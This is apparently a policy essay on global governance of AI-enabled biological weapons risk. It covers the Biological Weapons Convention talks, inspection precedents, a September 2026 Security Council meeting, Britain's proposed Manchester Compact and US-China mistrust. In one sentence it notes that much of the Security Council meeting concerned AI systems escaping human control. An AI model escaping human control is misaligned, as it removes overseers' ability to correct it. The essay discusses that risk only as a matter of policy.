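In 2022 the Convention's members set up a working group to strengthen it. The group's last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* (2026) gives 11 December as the closing date. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that Guterres urged delegates to agree on a report that week so that the next review conference could adopt it in 2027.

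The draft covers seven areas, from national laws to help for a state under attack. Its most developed parts are two new mechanisms, one for assessing scientific advances and one for helping members with peaceful biology. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes measurable progress on the science mechanism in August. Under the text agreed then, a review group would report to members every year and could set up temporary working groups on particular subjects. One of these groups could study AI. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures must also cover threats to agriculture and equipment.

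Verification is much further off. The August draft proposed another working group to discuss it, and delegates still disagreed about whether that group could consider legally binding arrangements. Even if they reached full agreement in December, the Convention would still have no inspectors.

By the end of August, delegates had provisionally accepted 93.5% of the text. This figure overstates their progress because the chair had set aside the hardest subjects, including economic sanctions and how far the new bodies would need consensus. Delegates' acceptance of each paragraph also depended on agreement on the whole report, so none of the paragraphs will bind them if the report fails.

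Any member can block the result. According to CBW Events, Iran and Russia were the two delegations that had objected to the general direction in recent sessions. The United States objected to letting donors that aren't parties to the Convention, such as the European Union, pay into a fund for poorer members, and it questioned wording about legally binding verification.

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". If the 2027 conference only starts another process instead of launching the new mechanisms, members might have to wait for them until the following conference, in 2032.

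#### Trump's verification system

In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) advised diplomats to focus more on using the political opening than on the details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* was more sceptical, given more than two decades of American opposition to verification.

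AI could help with verification by comparing the yearly declarations that members already submit about their laboratories with scientific papers, trade records and satellite images. But somebody would still have to visit the laboratory to explain an odd result. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that an AI system can't create a verification regime that states haven't agreed to. The questions American delegates asked in August about binding measures suggest that Trump's speech hadn't settled the matter in Washington.

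### What inspectors can count

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has much stronger verification measures. Members declare their chemical weapons stocks and the factories that handle certain listed chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit those factories. They also watched members destroy their declared stockpiles, which ended in 2023. A member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory at short notice, though none ever has.

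The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to make them. Its inspectors measure a country's material and compare it with the country's records. They also seal containers and install cameras. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The agency then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access and lets them look for traces of undeclared work. The agreement applies only to countries that accept it.

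Both systems rely on things that are hard to make and can be counted. A nuclear bomb takes kilograms of uranium or plutonium, and producing them takes large, distinctive plants. Biological weapons involve much less that can be counted, because a small sample can grow into a large one and a legitimate laboratory may hold the same organism as a weapons laboratory. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, notes that earlier negotiators considered restricting breweries because their equipment can also be used to make biological weapons.

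Lewis also cites the 1998 American bombing of a Sudanese medicine factory, after analysts drew the wrong conclusion from satellite images and a soil sample. He says the suspicion was of biological weapons, but the United States alleged a link to chemical weapons. The example still supports his point that remote evidence can mislead when no one visits the site to check it.

Inspections for biological weapons can work. In the 1990s, UN inspectors in Iraq noticed that the country had imported far more material for growing microbes than its hospitals could use, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. The inspectors had exceptional powers, imposed on a country that had just lost a war. No government would accept the same powers voluntarily, but a less intrusive inspection regime could still compare purchases with declared needs.

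Training a leading general-purpose model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so a large data centre is about as hard to hide as a uranium enrichment plant. An inspector could record a digital fingerprint of a model's weights when testers examine it and later check that the company is running the same model, but nobody could prove that no other copy exists. Counting chips would also miss many biological design tools, which need far fewer of them.

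The organisational lessons carry over better than the technical ones. Both inspectorates have permanent expert staff, rules for protecting commercial secrets and regular contact with the industries they inspect. The Biological Weapons Convention has only a tiny support unit in Geneva.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

France convened the UN Security Council's first meeting to focus specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Much of the meeting concerned AI systems escaping human control, but biological weapons were the main example of misuse.

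Dario Amodei wanted countries to begin with narrow agreements that everyone could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Stanciuc, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, 2026). He also asked for systems that let states assess models and verify each other's commitments, for common testing standards, and for a way to notify other countries of serious incidents (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

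A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would be the easiest part of an international agreement to negotiate because it largely repeats existing law. States have already given up biological weapons, however they are made, and a 2004 Security Council resolution requires every country to prevent terrorists from acquiring them. A new ban would add something only if it came with duties, such as testing models for biological abilities or making developers report serious misuse, and those would be harder to agree on.

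Sam Altman asked for similar standards and a fast system for reporting and classifying incidents. He also said companies should build systems only if they have strong evidence that they can keep those systems safe. This rule would be demanding if anyone other than the company judged the evidence.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, went further and called for licensing of the most advanced AI, which, unlike a standard, would let an authority refuse permission. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice, saying "The race is not a law of nature." Anthropic's delay in November confirmed that companies do have a choice, but licensing would matter most for those that choose not to delay.

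Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, worried more about concentrated power. He called for wider use of open-source AI and suggested compulsory sharing of "full agent traces", the complete records of what an AI agent did. Such records could help everyone fix the weakness behind a computer break-in like the one his company suffered in July. But a full record of an agent working on a dangerous virus might teach readers how to repeat the work, so biology would need an exception.

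The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot were also due to speak, according to Zhang's *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting includes no remarks by either company, and Stanciuc's list of the briefers omits them. China's government called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

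Britain supported the companies' appeal. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband argued that the companies were admitting they could not prevent disaster alone, and added that "they are right" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). The American representative, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". Six days later, Amodei's and Altman's companies signed the voluntary White House accord, which contains no requests to other governments.

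Kratsios's wording would allow the United States to reject a new world body and still exchange warnings with another government, or support a science mechanism inside a treaty it has already joined. His position would be much harder to reconcile with Bengio's licences.

### Britain and the Manchester Compact

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a forum of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it to broker a global agreement on AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker in September. Koopman (2026) reports in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* that Burnham thinks governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions.

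The plan became more definite on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says that people must always keep control of AI. The proposed Manchester Compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) describes the compact in much the same way. None of these principles is specific to biology, but incident reports and independent checks could cover biological misuse if the detailed terms included it.

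The G20 suits this task in some ways. Its members include the United States, China, the European Union, India and Russia, so it covers nearly every major AI developer with far fewer governments than the UN. If each government independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 98% for two governments, 82% for 20 and 16% for 185. Real governments follow allies and trade concessions, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they help explain why near-universal treaties that need consensus move so slowly.

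However, the G20 can't make law and has no permanent staff. Its leaders welcomed non-binding AI principles in 2019, and the Compact could easily end up non-binding too. The Financial Stability Board is a more encouraging precedent. G20 leaders set it up at their last London summit, in April 2009, in response to the financial crisis. The Board can't punish countries, but it has a secretariat, writes standards with national regulators and publishes reviews of how well its members follow them. A similar board for AI could start work without a treaty.

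Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament. Waiting makes some sense, since a global standard might soon replace any domestic rules. But it may weaken Britain's case for an agreement, because Britain would be asking other countries to accept independent checks that its own law doesn't require. Its guidance on DNA screening is also still voluntary.

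The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a Politico report from early December, describes the plan as a diplomatic minefield. Burnham has to deal with American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies on a tight timetable. If the United States refuses to sign, the other members could go ahead without it, but their agreement would then leave out the country whose companies build the most capable models.

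### The United States and China

The day after the Security Council met, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping held a summit in Washington. Beforehand, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Borenstein and Peltz. By 2 October, however, Trump had publicly rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at the summit, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

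Mistrust extends well beyond biology. AFP's *China Says US Accusations of AI Theft Are 'Groundless'* (2026) reports that in September an American cyber-defence agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and other leading Chinese developers of copying the abilities of American models on an industrial scale, and that China called the accusation groundless. The alleged method was distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers.

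NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* warns that the AI rivalry between the United States and China could encourage biological weapons. American politicians and companies describe AI as enormously powerful and say China must not catch up. Chinese leaders might conclude that the United States could use its lead to build new weapons, and start preparing their own. American intelligence would then notice those preparations and treat them as a threat. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive steps frighten the other. NTI doesn't show that such a dilemma is happening, but weak inspection makes one more likely because neither government can check what the other's biologists are doing.

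Lewis doubts that negotiations would achieve much. The Cold War treaties followed the Cuban missile crisis, which frightened both sides, and he sees no similar shared fear of AI. He thinks China believes it can manage the risks without pausing development, and that it might enter talks mainly to slow the United States. He recalls that in earlier arms talks China proposed limits that covered American weapons but not its own.

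Lewis's argument is stronger against a general slowdown than against an agreement about biology. Requiring developers in both countries to withhold the most dangerous help with viruses would do little harm to either country's economy or armed forces, and an engineered outbreak could hurt both countries, whoever started it. Lewis plays down the danger by writing that nobody has used biological weapons except in two small attacks. This leaves out the anthrax letters of 2001 and Japan's attacks on China in the Second World War, which give China its own reasons to take the threat seriously.

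Narrow agreements are possible even between rivals. In 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the Geneva talks in August 2026 were less promising. China wanted the draft to acknowledge the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for biologists that Chinese and American institutions had developed together. The United States proposed deleting the sentence. If the two countries can't agree to mention a voluntary code, a joint standard for testing models is probably some way off.

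A channel for warnings is the most realistic first step. It would need a named office in each country, an agreed list of what to report, and staff who could answer at any hour. Neither country would have to reveal its models or let in inspectors.

### What an international body could do

Proposals for "global governance" combine tasks that differ greatly in how much power they would take from governments.

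| Task | Information needed | Powers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Set shared tests | Results from models with their safeguards off | Access to models, by law or by consent |
| Exchange incident reports | Prompt accounts in a common format | A duty to report, and a duty to keep details secret |
| Verify claims | Records of computing use, model fingerprints, laboratory purchases | Entry to data centres and laboratories |
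| Help poorer states | What laws, staff and equipment each country lacks | A budget and an invitation |

Shared tests would let governments understand each other's results. An international body could publish the general method, keep the dangerous questions secret and let national institutes such as CAISI run the tests. Government testing institutes from several friendly countries have run joint exercises since 2024. A test that China also accepted would be more useful, because Chinese developers publish many of the best open-weight models.

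Incident reports first need a common definition, as Bengio told the Security Council. Anthropic disclosed five cases of concerning biological research in September, and NTI notes that Google reported one user who tried to produce a guide to developing a biological weapon. Nobody can tell whether Anthropic's models attract more misuse or the company looks harder for it and counts more kinds of activity. A body that received both companies' records in the same format could find out.

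Governments will also hesitate to report if doing so harms them. Under World Health Organization rules, countries must report a potential international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. When South African scientists promptly announced the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in 2021, other countries responded by banning flights. If a country reported a dangerous AI model, others might similarly ban its companies. An exchange would work better if its members promised in advance not to punish each other for prompt reports.

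Verification needs the most intrusive powers, and what inspectors would need to see depends on the claim they are checking. If a government says its companies tested a model before release, inspectors can check the test records and the model's fingerprint. If it says nobody in the country is using AI to make weapons, they would have to examine laboratories, and would face the same problems that have defeated efforts to verify the Biological Weapons Convention. A sensible agreement would therefore begin with promises that outsiders can check.

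The Geneva talks have been stuck on who may pay to help poorer states, though such help ought to be the least controversial task. Many of these states need laws, laboratory inspectors and affordable DNA screening, which IBBIS already tries to provide. India noted in August that negotiators had moved from compulsory to voluntary contributions to seek consensus. The Netherlands said it probably wouldn't contribute by itself if the EU couldn't be a donor.

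### Objections to international control

International bodies often move more slowly than AI develops. The Stimson Center wrote of an earlier Security Council debate on AI that the UN designed many of its procedures "in an era of telegrams". Even with the Chemical Weapons Convention's faster procedure for updating its lists of chemicals, members took 20 months after the March 2018 nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury, England, to agree to add such agents. Open-weight AI models could catch up with today's closed ones in a fraction of that time. An agreement that named particular models or scores would be out of date before it took effect.

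Governments can move quickly when they are frightened. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until Swedish instruments detected the radiation. A convention requiring countries to give early notice of such accidents was in force by the end of October. Diplomats could draft a similar text on AI and biology now, so that it is ready if a serious incident makes governments willing to adopt it. Governments would still need to treat a near miss as seriously as a disaster.

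An international body might also spread the knowledge it was meant to contain. A list of the most dangerous questions, with correct answers, would be valuable to any state weapons programme, and some members might send staff to copy it. The IAEA faced this problem when Libya gave up its nuclear programme and inspectors found weapon designs. It relied on specialists from nuclear-armed states to examine the designs. Biology has no such group of recognised weapon states, so the safest course is to leave the most sensitive tests with national institutes and share only the conclusions. Other members would then have to trust those conclusions more than they might like.

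States can also cheat. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it had declared, but investigators later found that its air force had gone on using chemical weapons. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Inspections didn't stop either government, but they helped establish what each had done, which made it easier for other states to justify sanctions. A state that cheated with biological weapons might not even be found out, so there is good reason to maintain national defences even when a treaty exists.

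A regime could be unfair even if everyone obeyed it. The countries with the best models and laboratories would write most of the tests and decide who may use the most dangerous data. Some delegations in Geneva usually have only one person available and couldn't follow the parallel meetings in August. Importing countries have complained for decades that exporters use security as an excuse to deny them equipment, while exporters insist on their right to refuse risky sales.

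Talks on sharing pathogens show what a fairer bargain might involve. WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026) describes a proposed system for a faster and more equitable response to pandemics, in which countries would promptly share samples and genetic data and get a share of the resulting vaccines and treatments. Controls on pathogen data could undermine this bargain if scientists in a country that supplied data had to ask a foreign board for permission to use it. Giving such countries seats on the board would help, as would paying for secure computers in their institutes.

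An agreement restrains only those who join it, and careless states have the least reason to join. Environmental treaties have dealt with this by restricting trade. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, bars its members from trading the chemicals it controls with countries outside it, so staying out is expensive. Members of a biosecurity agreement could likewise refuse to sell synthesis machines or advanced chips to countries that don't require screening. This might persuade some reluctant governments, but importing countries would see it as another denial of technology unless the members also helped them meet the standard.
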